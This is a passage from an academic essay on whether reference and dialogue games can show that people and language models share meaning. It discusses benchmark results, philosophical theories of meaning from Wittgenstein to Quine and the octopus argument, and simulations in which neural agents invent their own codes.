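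Large language models have since changed the purpose of such games. Kouwenhoven's thesis, *Collaborative meaning-making* (2025), presents interaction as an addition to training on text, not a replacement for it. He draws on Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke, who argued in *Humans learn language from situated communicative interactions* (2024) that current models rely too heavily on learning what words mean from the words around them, and that training should include the situations and purposes in which people talk. Models already learn from human ratings of their answers, but Kouwenhoven points out that only the model adapts in this process. An experiment in *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) let both sides adapt, and people managed to build a working vocabulary with Llama 3 70B.

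### What success would be evidence of

Premise 2 relies on the difference between giving the right answers and understanding them. The best-known illustration is John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules from books. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle held that nothing in it does. If this objection works against question lists, it also works against reference games, since a large enough set of rules could cover those too.

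Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, reply that Searle's thought experiment depends on a notion of "real" understanding that his followers rarely explain. If a fluent speaker of Chinese replaced the person with the rule books, nobody outside would notice a difference. People cannot observe understanding in each other either. They attribute understanding, beliefs and desires to each other because doing so makes behaviour easier to predict. For example, if we assume that a person running towards a bus stop wants to catch the bus, we can predict that the person will wave to the driver. On this pragmatic view, which the researchers take from Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty, the question to ask about a model is when attributing understanding to it is useful.

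A defender of Searle can answer that two things may differ even if no outside observer can detect the difference. Van Dijk and colleagues set this objection aside as one no test could settle, rather than refuting it. They also accept that scientists may want more from an attribution than everyday users do. For example, it might have to fit with what neuroscientists know about mental states in the brain, which isn't guaranteed.

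The pragmatic view suits communication tests because players who coordinate have to predict how their partner will interpret a message. But if question lists were better than games at predicting how a model behaves, a pragmatist should prefer question lists. A high score on either kind of test doesn't guarantee success with ordinary users.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that succeeding by a method no person would use does not, by itself, count against a model. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A model that had learned a general method for addition would be competent at it even if people add in a different way, whereas a model that looked up sums in a huge memorised table would not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. They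 use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method unlike a person's is enough to count against a model.

By this standard, the problem with the two-symbol code is that it does not carry over to other tasks, not that it is unlike human speech. A listener who saw a dog on its own could not say whether it was a 1 or a 2, because there would be nothing to compare it with. The same reasoning weakens premise 2. Patterns in text can include general methods as well as memorised answers, so answering from such patterns counts against understanding only if the patterns fail in new cases.

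### What a game adds to a list of questions

An experimenter can introduce new referents without a game, so premise 3 does not by itself support using games. They could photograph baskets that nobody has seen before, or define a made-up word, and write ordinary questions about them. A model could not have memorised those answers either.

Simple feedback is also easy to add, since the examiner can mark each answer before asking the next question. But a partner's reply can be more informative than a mark. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without using certain related words. The target is "ugly". The speaker offers "something that is not pleasing to the eye", and the listener guesses "eyesore". The speaker now knows that the listener is thinking of a thing instead of a quality,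 and can correct this with the next clue. A question writer could prepare such replies for likely clues, but not for every clue a speaker might think of.

Consequences are harder to put into a list. In an example from Gauthier and Mordatch, an agent carrying a box of eggs asks if there is a table nearby, hears that there is one to its left, and puts the box down on it. The table is missing a leg, so the box slides off and the eggs break. They used the example to criticize text-only worlds like the one in the 2015 roadmap, where an agent would have to ask about everything it could not see. A question about what happens to eggs on a table with a missing leg would reveal the missing leg, which the agent failed to check for. For a model's choices to have consequences, later parts of the test have to depend on what it did earlier. A simulator can provide this without a partner.

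A test question can also describe a misunderstanding and ask the model to repair it. But people in conversation usually don't announce a misunderstanding, so part of the skill is noticing it. A test writer could hide a misunderstanding in a transcript and ask the model for the next turn. This would test most of what repair involves, but it wouldn't show whether the repair worked, because that depends on how a listener responds.

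An easy and useful test of adaptation to a partner could also use a fixed record. An experimenter could give a model the record of five rounds with one partner, ask for a sixth description, and then ask for a description for a newcomer. A model that adapted as people do would give the old partner a short description and the newcomer a long one. But the partner in the record can't change in response to the model. In a live game, each player responds to the other, and they may settle on a description that neither would have chosen alone, so nobody could write down the correct answer beforehand.

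The case for games is therefore strongest when the partner is live and both players can change what a message means. Well-written questions could provide much of what games otherwise offer.

### Dialogue games as benchmarks

The computational linguist David Schlangen has advocated such tests for some years. In *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (2023), he urged language researchers to build testbeds for the full complexity of face-to-face interaction, not just tasks that fit their existing methods. His group's benchmark, clembench, is a more modest step toward that.

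Schlangen and colleagues present the dialogue game as a third way of evaluating models. Tests with stored answers give the examiner control but usually involve no interaction. On sites such as LM Arena, users bring their own requests and choose between different models' replies, which is interactive but gives the examiner little control. In a dialogue game, the examiner sets the task and the players produce the conversation. A program called the game master explains the rules, passes messages between the players, checks that each message follows the rules, and scores the result. The game needs no stored answers because its rules determine who has succeeded. The same model normally plays both players' roles.

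The latest results come from Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, who ran nine models through 14 games in 30 languages. The overall score multiplies the share of games that a model completes without breaking the rules by the average quality of its play in those games. In English, six of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Games completed | Quality | Overall score |
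|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 93.6 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1% | 89.6 | 84.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 91.9% | 74.2 | 68.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.4% | 74.3 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.1% | 74.3 | 64.8 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 53.4% | 40.1 | 21.4 |

Nemotron, GLM and DeepSeek played almost equally well in the games they completed, but Nemotron ranks above the other two because it completed more. Some of the rules concern format, such as the rule in Taboo that the speaker's message must start with "CLUE:". A model could lose points by breaking such a rule even if it understood its partner. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a lack of the competence under test. Readers can easily make this mistake if they look only at the overall score, and not separately at how many games a model completed and how well it played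 them.

There is weak evidence that the games measure something that other benchmarks do not. Hakimov and colleagues compared the English ranking of five models with their rankings elsewhere, using Kendall's τ. Five models form ten pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by ten. It was 0.60 for LM Arena (eight pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders), 0.40 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 0.20 for the very hard academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and zero for BrowseComp. But with so few models, one changed pair moves τ by 0.2. The lowest agreement was also with a test of agents that search the web, rather than with a plain list of questions. Schlangen and colleagues also cite a comparison by Momentè and colleagues (2025), who found that games distinguished between models more finely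 than static tests and recommended using both.

Clembench has two weaknesses as a test of the argument for games. Its players mostly use existing words with their existing meanings. Also, a model may have seen some of the material, because the word lists come from public sources and transcripts of earlier runs are online. Hakimov and colleagues reply that the ability to play cannot leak, because knowing a target word does not help a model that fails to follow the feedback rules over five turns. This is a fair defence of the benchmark, but it is a weaker claim than premise 3.

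The other weakness is self-play, because two copies of a model have had the same training. A clue may work between them because they share associations, without either adapting to the other. Comparisons with people are also scarce, and the 2026 study has no human baseline. In 2025, Schlangen and colleagues reported an average quality of 86.9 for people on four of the games, with a perfect score in the reference game, compared with 82.2 for OpenAI's o3-mini, then the best model on their leaderboard.

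### Cost, shared credit and artificial tasks

Games with people are expensive, which Lazaridou and colleagues gave as a reason to leave people out of training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal would need a lot of human tutoring, but assumed that people would be willing because they tend to treat robots as social partners. Self-play is far cheaper. The 400 English games cost $24.70 for GPT-5.4, or about six cents each, but self-play saves this money by leaving out the person whose understanding the model is supposed to share.

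Game scores are also noisy. The 2026 benchmark included 30 episodes of the reference game per language, and each model played them once. If a model succeeds in 90% of 30 independent rounds, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or about 5.5 percentage points, which gives a margin of roughly 11 points either way. More rounds would reduce this, but rounds played by the same pair of people are not independent, so experiments with people also need more pairs.

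A more fundamental objection is that the score measures the pair's performance, not the model's alone. Suppose a model describes baskets to a person, who picks correctly 80% of the time. The model may have described them badly and the person guessed well, or the other way round. Experimenters can tell which happened by changing one player at a time. If similar listeners picked correctly 95% of the time when people described the same baskets, the model's descriptions would be the likely cause of the difference.

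Another possible reply is that the pair is the right thing to measure, because in Lewis's signalling game neither player's strategy alone gives a signal its meaning. If so, success is evidence that this pair has coordinated, which changes the argument's conclusion. Success is evidence about the model only to the extent that the model also succeeds with other partners, and even then, more than one interpretation of the signals may fit the same successes.

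Finally, the tasks are small and artificial. Mikolov and colleagues expected this complaint because earlier AI researchers had built systems for toy-block worlds, whose properties might differ greatly from those of real settings. They compared their simulated world to primary school, where pupils learn arithmetic from contrived problems and later use it in real life. This is a reasonable hope for training, but it is less convincing for testing, where the question is whether the skill has carried over. A small task also leaves room for shortcuts like the two-symbol code. However, the game's small size allowed Lazaridou and colleagues to inspect the speaker's network and work out how it used the two symbols, which would have been much harder with an ordinary conversation.

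## What philosophers require for shared meaning

Suppose a person and a model both use "the rabbit with feet" for the same basket, and the listener picks that basket every time. Whether the two share a meaning depends partly on what a meaning is, and philosophers have set very different standards. This pair already meets the least demanding one. Other standards also depend on what the speaker intended, where the words came from, or how the model came to respond to baskets.

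### Use, intention and convention

The least demanding standard is one readers often take from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Near the start of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes a builder and an assistant whose only words are "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out a word, and the assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein asks the reader to think of this as a complete primitive language, without mentioning what the two men picture or intend. Later, he writes that for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language.

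Wittgenstein's builders are playing something close to a reference game. If meaning is only use, two players who reliably pick the right basket share the meaning of their signals, at least within the game. But the builders also use "slab" to put up a wall, and a word that only helps someone pick one picture out of several has a much narrower use. The two-symbol code that Lazaridou's networks developed had no use outside the game. A follower of Wittgenstein would therefore want to know what else the players can do with a new word, such as count the rabbits or follow an instruction to move one.

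In "Meaning" (1957), Paul Grice argued that, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to have an effect on an audience, and intends this to happen because the audience recognises the intention. He compared showing Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X to drawing the same scene for him. Mr X would learn about this from the photograph whatever the person showing it intended. He would learn something from the drawing only by recognising that the person wants to tell him about it. Grice counted only the drawing as a case of meaning something.

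By Grice's standard, a correct pick proves little, because players can succeed without the intentions he requires. Lazaridou's networks succeeded although neither had to represent what the other would recognise. Changing what the listener can see would provide better evidence. A speaker who relies on recognition should stop saying "the one on the left" to a listener whose pictures are in a different order. Even if a model did this, a sceptic could say that it only behaves as if it had intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the view that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning, and denies that models' words have meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) thought that language models probably do a form of implicit planning, evaluating the consequences of what they produce, although less well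 than people do.

In *Convention*, the book that introduced the signalling game, David Lewis also required common knowledge among the players. His hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, had a telephone system that used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents developed a convention that the original caller would ring back. Almost everyone did this, expected others to do it, and preferred to do it as long as the others did, though it would have worked just as well for the other person to ring back. Lewis counts such a regularity as a convention only if these facts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone has reason to believe them, has reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe them, and so on.

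Success over many rounds shows a regularity in a pair's behavior. An experimenter can test for some of Lewis's other conditions for a convention, for example by having the speaker swap two labels and seeing whether the listener follows. Common knowledge is harder to detect. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two people, separately, that their partner is a machine with a fixed code. Both adapt until they score perfectly. But neither believes that the other expects anything, so by Lewis's definition they have no convention.

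### Two speakers and a shared object

Wittgenstein, Grice and Lewis describe people whose words are clearly about something. In *Externalisms*, Davidson asked what makes a response about one thing instead of another. When someone sees a cow and says "cow", the causes of that response include the cow, the stimulation of the person's nerve endings and, far enough back, the big bang. An observer will naturally pick the cow as the relevant cause, but this choice reflects what stands out to the observer.

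Davidson's solution was to add a second creature. When two creatures look at a cow, the cow is the common cause of their responses, even though their retinal images differ. Davidson calls this triangulation because two lines of sight meet at the object. Each creature must also observe how the other responds, as when two lionesses corner a gazelle and each watches both the prey and the other lioness. If one creature responds to a fake cow as if it were real and the other does not, they can notice the difference themselves, which makes the idea of a mistake possible. Sunflowers also respond alike when they turn to face the sun, but they cannot misapply concepts because they have none.

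Davidson presents the triangle as a necessary condition for thought and language, so a successful game could show only that a pair has met one requirement. Some games do not show even that. Agreement between two copies of a model, for example, closely resembles the case of the sunflowers. If the listener cannot reply and the speaker never learns what the listener picked, one side of the triangle is missing. When players see the same picture of a basket, the most recent cause they share is the image file, not the basket. If an experimenter gave each player a photograph from a different angle, the most recent shared cause would be the basket itself.

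Davidson also discussed machines directly in his essay "Turing's Test". Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. Davidson objected that a machine can think only if it means something by its answers, and that an interpreter can find out what it means only by observing which things in their shared world cause its responses. He accepted that the interrogator should judge the machine from outside, but thought the test hid too much of what could be observed from there. A reference game reveals some of this, because the experimenter can replace the rabbit basket and check whether the description changes. However, Davidson also required the machine to have a history of engaging with people and objects, which a short game can't provide.

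Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, replied that causal connections matter for some concepts but not for thinking in general. A brain in a vat with no connection to water or Plato could not think about either. But it could dream, do mathematics and have the concept of a leg, since that concept depends on knowing what legs do. If this is right, a machine without the causal connections Davidson requires would lack certain concepts, but it might still think.

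### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, where an intent concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, wants a change in the room. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so training a system on more text would not give it the intents.

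Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A. Because it has never seen the objects mentioned in the messages, Bender and Koller say that it could not pick out a word's referent from a set of physical alternatives, which is the listener's task in a reference game.

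The octopus then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. As long as A wants only small talk, replies like B's earlier ones are good enough. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. A may accept this, but only because A assumes that the sender means something and supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. A useful answer has to connect words to the sticks and the bear, which the octopus cannot do.

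The decisive test is therefore interactive. The octopus can pass for B only until its partner has a new problem and needs an answer to act on. When Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2 in December 2019, the model produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

A reference game fits this argument well because it reveals the meanings that a text corpus leaves out. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models a turn of dialogue with four variables: the meaning the speaker intends, the context, the utterance, and the meaning the listener infers. An ordinary text corpus records the utterance and some of the context. In a reference game, the experimenter also knows the intended target and can see from the listener's pick which object the listener inferred. The game therefore directly tests whether the listener has recovered the speaker's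 intent, although that intent is very simple.

The octopus argument does not predict that vision-language models will fail such a test. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with other data, such as photos. GPT-5.2 takes images as input, so, unlike the octopus, it is not limited to text.

Text-only models have also done better than the octopus. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the replacement. A sceptic who still denies that the octopus's messages mean anything has to rely on an intuition like the one behind Searle's Chinese Room. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025)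 compares the octopus to the Chinese Room.

### Replies to the octopus

Even before ChatGPT, researchers disagreed about whether a model trained only on text could understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, in which about half agreed that such a model could do so in a non-trivial sense.

One reply is that people can refer to things they have had no contact with. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, take this idea from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. They imagine Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false. But when Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he still says something about Peano, because he belongs to a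 community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would say nothing about anyone, because they don't belong to that community. A model's training text contains uses of the name that also go back to Peano, so the model's "Peano" may refer to him too.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer, because it is unclear whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the right way. They compare a model to Izzy, an imaginary person who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through text on a screen. They expect most people to accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. Reference might still require an implicit intention to use words as one's community does. Children have this intention and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do. *The Outputs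 of Large Language Models are Meaningless* accepts that reference can depend on facts the speaker doesn't know, but denies that this makes intention unnecessary, because someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature.

If reference depends on history, a reference game is a poor test of it for ordinary words. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech and would do no better than chance with pictures of the two trees. Yet a speaker who calls an elm a beech is mistaken, because the word "beech" still refers to beeches. Invented signals have no earlier history, so a game might help create the reference it was supposed to test. Kripke describes an initial baptism, in which someone attaches a word to an object, followed by a chain of later uses. A game could provide both, provided that a model can take part in such a practice.

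Piantadosi and Hill question whether meaning needs reference. "Aphid-sized accordion" is easy to understand, although no such thing exists. The stamps people have seen also don't settle what counts as a postage stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and people would still recognise them because they know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. On this view, a word's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, which is its place in a network of related concepts. Text can reveal much of this network because people used it to write the text. The octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", including what coconuts look like, but it has other parts. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that whether language models grasp meaning depends on whether meaning is only reference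 or also includes what Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents its referent.

If meaning is mostly conceptual role, picking the right basket tests only one part of it, and Piantadosi and Hill regard that part as optional. A better test would be to ask players what follows from the new description. For example, a player who has agreed to call a basket "scary rodent" should realise that it would be a poor present for someone afraid of mice. Even good answers would be indirect evidence, since Piantadosi and Hill think we can determine what a system means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other.

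Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, accept that reference is needed and argue that language models can achieve it. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Only one of them, referential grounding, connects a representation to something in the world, as symbol grounding is supposed to do. They argue that Harnad's solution connects a word such as "horse" to sensory representations but doesn't explain what connects those representations to horses. Conversational grounding has a similar problem, because partners who agree on an interpretation draw on representations they already have. Conversational grounding is still useful, since two speakers may connect the same word to different things and need to find this out.

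Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of referential grounding has two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. The state must also have the function of carrying that information, and it gets this function from a history of selection. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because doing so is why they have persisted. Language models can get information about the world from text, since people wrote the text in response to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière find the clearest case of selection in the training that follows text prediction. When human raters prefer the more accurate of two answers, this training strengthens internal states that help the model get facts right. They argue more tentatively that training on text prediction alone can sometimes be enough, just as a model trained only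 to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the board.

Success in a reference game is good evidence for the first condition, because a listener cannot keep beating chance without information about the pictures. It is much weaker evidence for the second, which concerns how the listener got that information. Researchers would need to examine the model's training to assess that. If developers trained the model on its success in such games, the games would be part of its history of selection.

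Another reply appeals to similarities between models of text and models of images. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations precisely enough to retrieve visual concepts from text alone. An octopus with enough text might therefore learn a lot about how coconuts compare with other visible things. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a mapping is not enough for reference, because some mapping between two sets of objects is trivially easy to find.

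Their own solution is also disputed. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Harnad thinks their solution misses the point. He argues that people can learn about things indirectly, through other people's descriptions, but only if they have already connected some of the words to their own experience. A system that has only descriptions is like someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese/Chinese dictionary.

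### Two readings of one signal

Even if both players' signals refer to something, a perfect score does not guarantee that they refer to the same thing. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in the life of a rabbit. Reference games have a more ordinary version of this problem, which experimenters can address.

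Suppose a person uses an invented signal, "wopa", for a basket shaped like a rabbit, and the model has learned to pick the basket with the longest ears. The two meanings lead to different picks only when another basket, such as one shaped like a donkey, has longer ears. If this happens in 5% of rounds, and the rounds are independent, the probability that it never happens in 30 rounds is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.21. About one such pair in five would therefore finish without any sign that they disagreed. It would take 59 rounds to bring this probability below 5%.

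The experimenter can do much better by choosing the distractors, which are the candidates other than the target. Putting a long-eared donkey beside the rabbit in every round would expose the difference immediately. The chance of missing it depends heavily on how often the readings lead to different picks:

| Share of rounds in which the readings differ | Missed after 10 rounds | Missed after 30 rounds | Missed after 60 rounds |
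|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.1% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

These figures assume that every round uses a new set of baskets. If the pair keeps seeing the same few baskets, 30 rounds may reveal little more than ten. A listener who shares the speaker's reading but slips in 5% of rounds has a 40% chance of making at least one error in ten rounds, so one wrong pick is weak evidence of a different reading. Picking the donkey nine times out of ten is strong evidence. A model that is told about its errors may also change its reading, and so learn from the test the meaning that the test was meant to check.

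The experimenter also has to think of the other reading before choosing distractors that tell the two readings apart. This may be harder with models than with people. In a post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' unusual training may lead them to track features that do not match human concepts. A reading based on such features could agree with the human one on almost every ordinary set of baskets, and experimenters might not think to test the exceptions.

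Quine's own examples belong in the first row of the table. Any picture that shows a rabbit also shows undetached rabbit parts, so no distractor can separate the two readings of "gavagai". Asking whether there is one gavagai or several doesn't separate them either, because the linguist has to translate "one" to ask the question and could adjust that translation to fit either reading.

Evidence about the players' internal workings could help decide between some interpretations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts two ways of working out what a speaker believes and means. Davidson's interpreter has only the speaker's behaviour, whereas Lewis's can also use physical facts, including internal mechanisms. Researchers who examined the model might find that its picks depend on a detector for ears. Quine, however, thought that even all the physical facts would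 not settle whether "gavagai" meant rabbits or rabbit parts.

This last kind of indeterminacy affects people too, so it is no special reason to doubt models. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model's words may be more indeterminate than a person's, because its training text comes from many speech communities, but they consider this a difference of degree. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about determinacy are misguided if a theory of representation is meant for scientific explanation. For an experimenter, the most important readings are those that would eventually lead the two players to act differently.

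### Reference and felt experience

Harnad's standard for symbol grounding is much higher than success with pictures. Meeting it would take a robot that could detect, categorise and act on the things its words refer to, in a way that fits what it says about them. Even then, Harnad is not sure that the robot would mean anything by its words as people do. People have conscious experience when they think about a horse, but a robot might pick out horses perfectly without feeling anything. Harnad thinks that such abilities may or may not be enough to ensure conscious meaning, and that we have no way to find out.

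If felt experience is part of meaning, success in any number of games cannot establish that a person and a model fully share meaning. It can establish only that they share the part that shows in behaviour, which is all the pragmatic view of understanding requires.

Reference also does not establish consciousness. Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One possible answer is that grounding would let a model's outputs be true or false regardless of how anyone interprets them. That would matter for a theory of meaning even if the model were not conscious.

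Mandelkern and Linzen mention that the intention needed for reference may require consciousness. If it did, any system whose words referred would be conscious. But success in a game would then be weaker evidence of reference, since a system without consciousness might also pick the right baskets.

Failed communication would not rule out consciousness either. Kuczynski's brain in a vat can dream, although it cannot refer to water. None of these philosophers argues that a system has moral status because it communicates successfully. Such an argument would also have to show either that the ability to refer matters morally, even in a system that feels nothing, or that it is a reliable sign of something else that matters morally.

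## Simulations of agents that invent their own codes

Some of the dispute about whether a language model's words refer to anything arises because the model learned those words from people. Simulations of emergent communication avoid this problem because their players start with meaningless signals, so any meaning the signals gain comes from the game. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) gives two reasons for running these simulations. They may shed light on how human language evolved, and agents that can communicate with each other and with people should be more useful. The best-known results are from 2016 to 2024 and used small neural networks that began without any language. More recent simulations often use language models instead.

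### How two networks learn a code

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars, in the same kind of two-picture game as *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*. In the basic version, both networks saw the same two photographs, and the speaker sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. Both received a reward of 1 if the listener picked the target and 0 otherwise. An existing image-recognition network first turned each photograph into a list of numbers, so the two networks did not have to learn to process images from scratch.

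The speaker gives each symbol a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a symbol according to them. The listener represents the symbol and both photographs as vectors, and is more likely to pick the photograph whose vector better matches the symbol's. Both networks learn by a rule called REINFORCE, which makes rewarded choices more likely. Suppose the speaker's probabilities for symbols A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it sends B, and the listener picks the correct photograph. The rule then raises B's score in proportion to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and lowers the scores of A and C in proportion to 0.5 and 0.2. If the listener had picked the wrong photograph, the reward would have been zero and the scores would not have changed.

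At first, the listener is right about half the time whatever the speaker sends. But if it happens to guess "dog" slightly more often when it receives B, then sending B earns more rewards when the target is a dog. The speaker starts to send B more often for dogs, which strengthens the listener's association between the two. After training, the networks succeeded in 99% to 100% of test rounds.

To check what the symbols stood for, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol that the speaker used most often for them. They then calculated purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. There were 20 categories, such as mammals and weapons. The highest purity was 46%, compared with 19% when the researchers shuffled the symbols among the objects. A simpler type of speaker used only two symbols, which roughly separated living from non-living things.

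To try to stop the two networks from relying on the details of a particular image, the researchers also showed them different photographs of the same kinds of object. For example, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier. In the most comparable design, purity rose from 41% to 45%, although its margin over chance fell slightly, from 23 to 21 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the symbols captured general properties of the objects, but later work disputed this.

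They also tested whether people could interpret a speaker whose training alternated between playing the game and labelling photographs with 100 English names, so that each symbol corresponded to a name. They showed people pairs of pictures, most of which had no obvious connection to the 100 names, and the speaker's word. People picked the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All ten people who saw "dolphin" correctly chose a picture of the sea. This suggests that people can understand a network that uses English words in new ways. The experiment did not test whether people could learn a code that networks had invented, because the labelling task had already linked the symbols to English.

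### Success without reusable parts

Human language is useful partly because it is compositional, which means that people can build new meanings by combining parts they already know. Someone who understands "red circle" and "blue square" can understand "red square" without having heard it before. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested whether agents develop compositional codes when they have no particular need to.

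One agent, the answerer, saw an object with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, which gives 64 possible objects. The other agent, the questioner, could not see the object and had to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. Only the questioner knew which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer sent one back. The agents trained on 80% of the objects, and the researchers then tested them on the rest. Random guessing would get both attributes right 1/16 of the time, or about 6%.

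| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. Such a codebook has no entry for a new object. When the answerer had twelve symbols, enough for one per colour, shape and style, the agents still didn't use them that way. The meaning of the answerer's second symbol depended on the first.

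The code became compositional only when the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The questioner then used one symbol to ask about shape and another to ask about colour. The answer 1 meant "triangle" after the first question and "blue" after the second. Even this code failed on about a quarter of the new cases. The test had only 78 cases (six possible questions for each of 13 new objects), but the difference between 20 and 58 correct answers is large. Training scores did not show this difference, because the agents scored 100% in training under all three conditions.

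### Topographic similarity

Researchers often use topographic similarity to measure how much structure a code has. For every pair of meanings, they calculate the distance between the meanings and the distance between their signals. The distance between meanings is often the number of attributes that differ. The distance between signals is usually the number of letters that must be changed, added or removed to turn one signal into the other. Topographic similarity is the correlation between these two lists of distances.

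Suppose two agents communicate about red and blue circles and squares. In the first code, red circle is *ap*, red square is *aq*, blue circle is *bp* and blue square is *bq*. The second code swaps the labels for the squares, so red square is *bq* and blue square is *aq*.

| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Letters that differ, first code | Letters that differ, second code |
|---|---|---|---|
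| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first code, the two distances match for every pair, so the correlation is 1. In the second, each list of distances has a mean of 4/3. The products of the paired deviations from this mean add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each list add up to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3) ÷ (4/3) = −0.5. Yet both codes allow perfect communication, because every object has its own label.

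There are 24 ways to assign the four labels to the four objects. Eight of these codes are fully regular and score 1, and the other 16 score −0.5. All 24 would earn the same reward, but agents that settled on one at random would have only a one in three chance of getting a fully regular code.

A code can have structure and still get a low score. In the second code above, the last letter always gives the shape, and only the first letter is irregular, because *a* means red for circles but blue for squares. *Shaping Shared Languages* points out that free word order, synonyms and homonyms can also lower the score of a compositional language. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) therefore adds measures for codes that do not simply place one part after another, such as those that fuse two attributes into one form.

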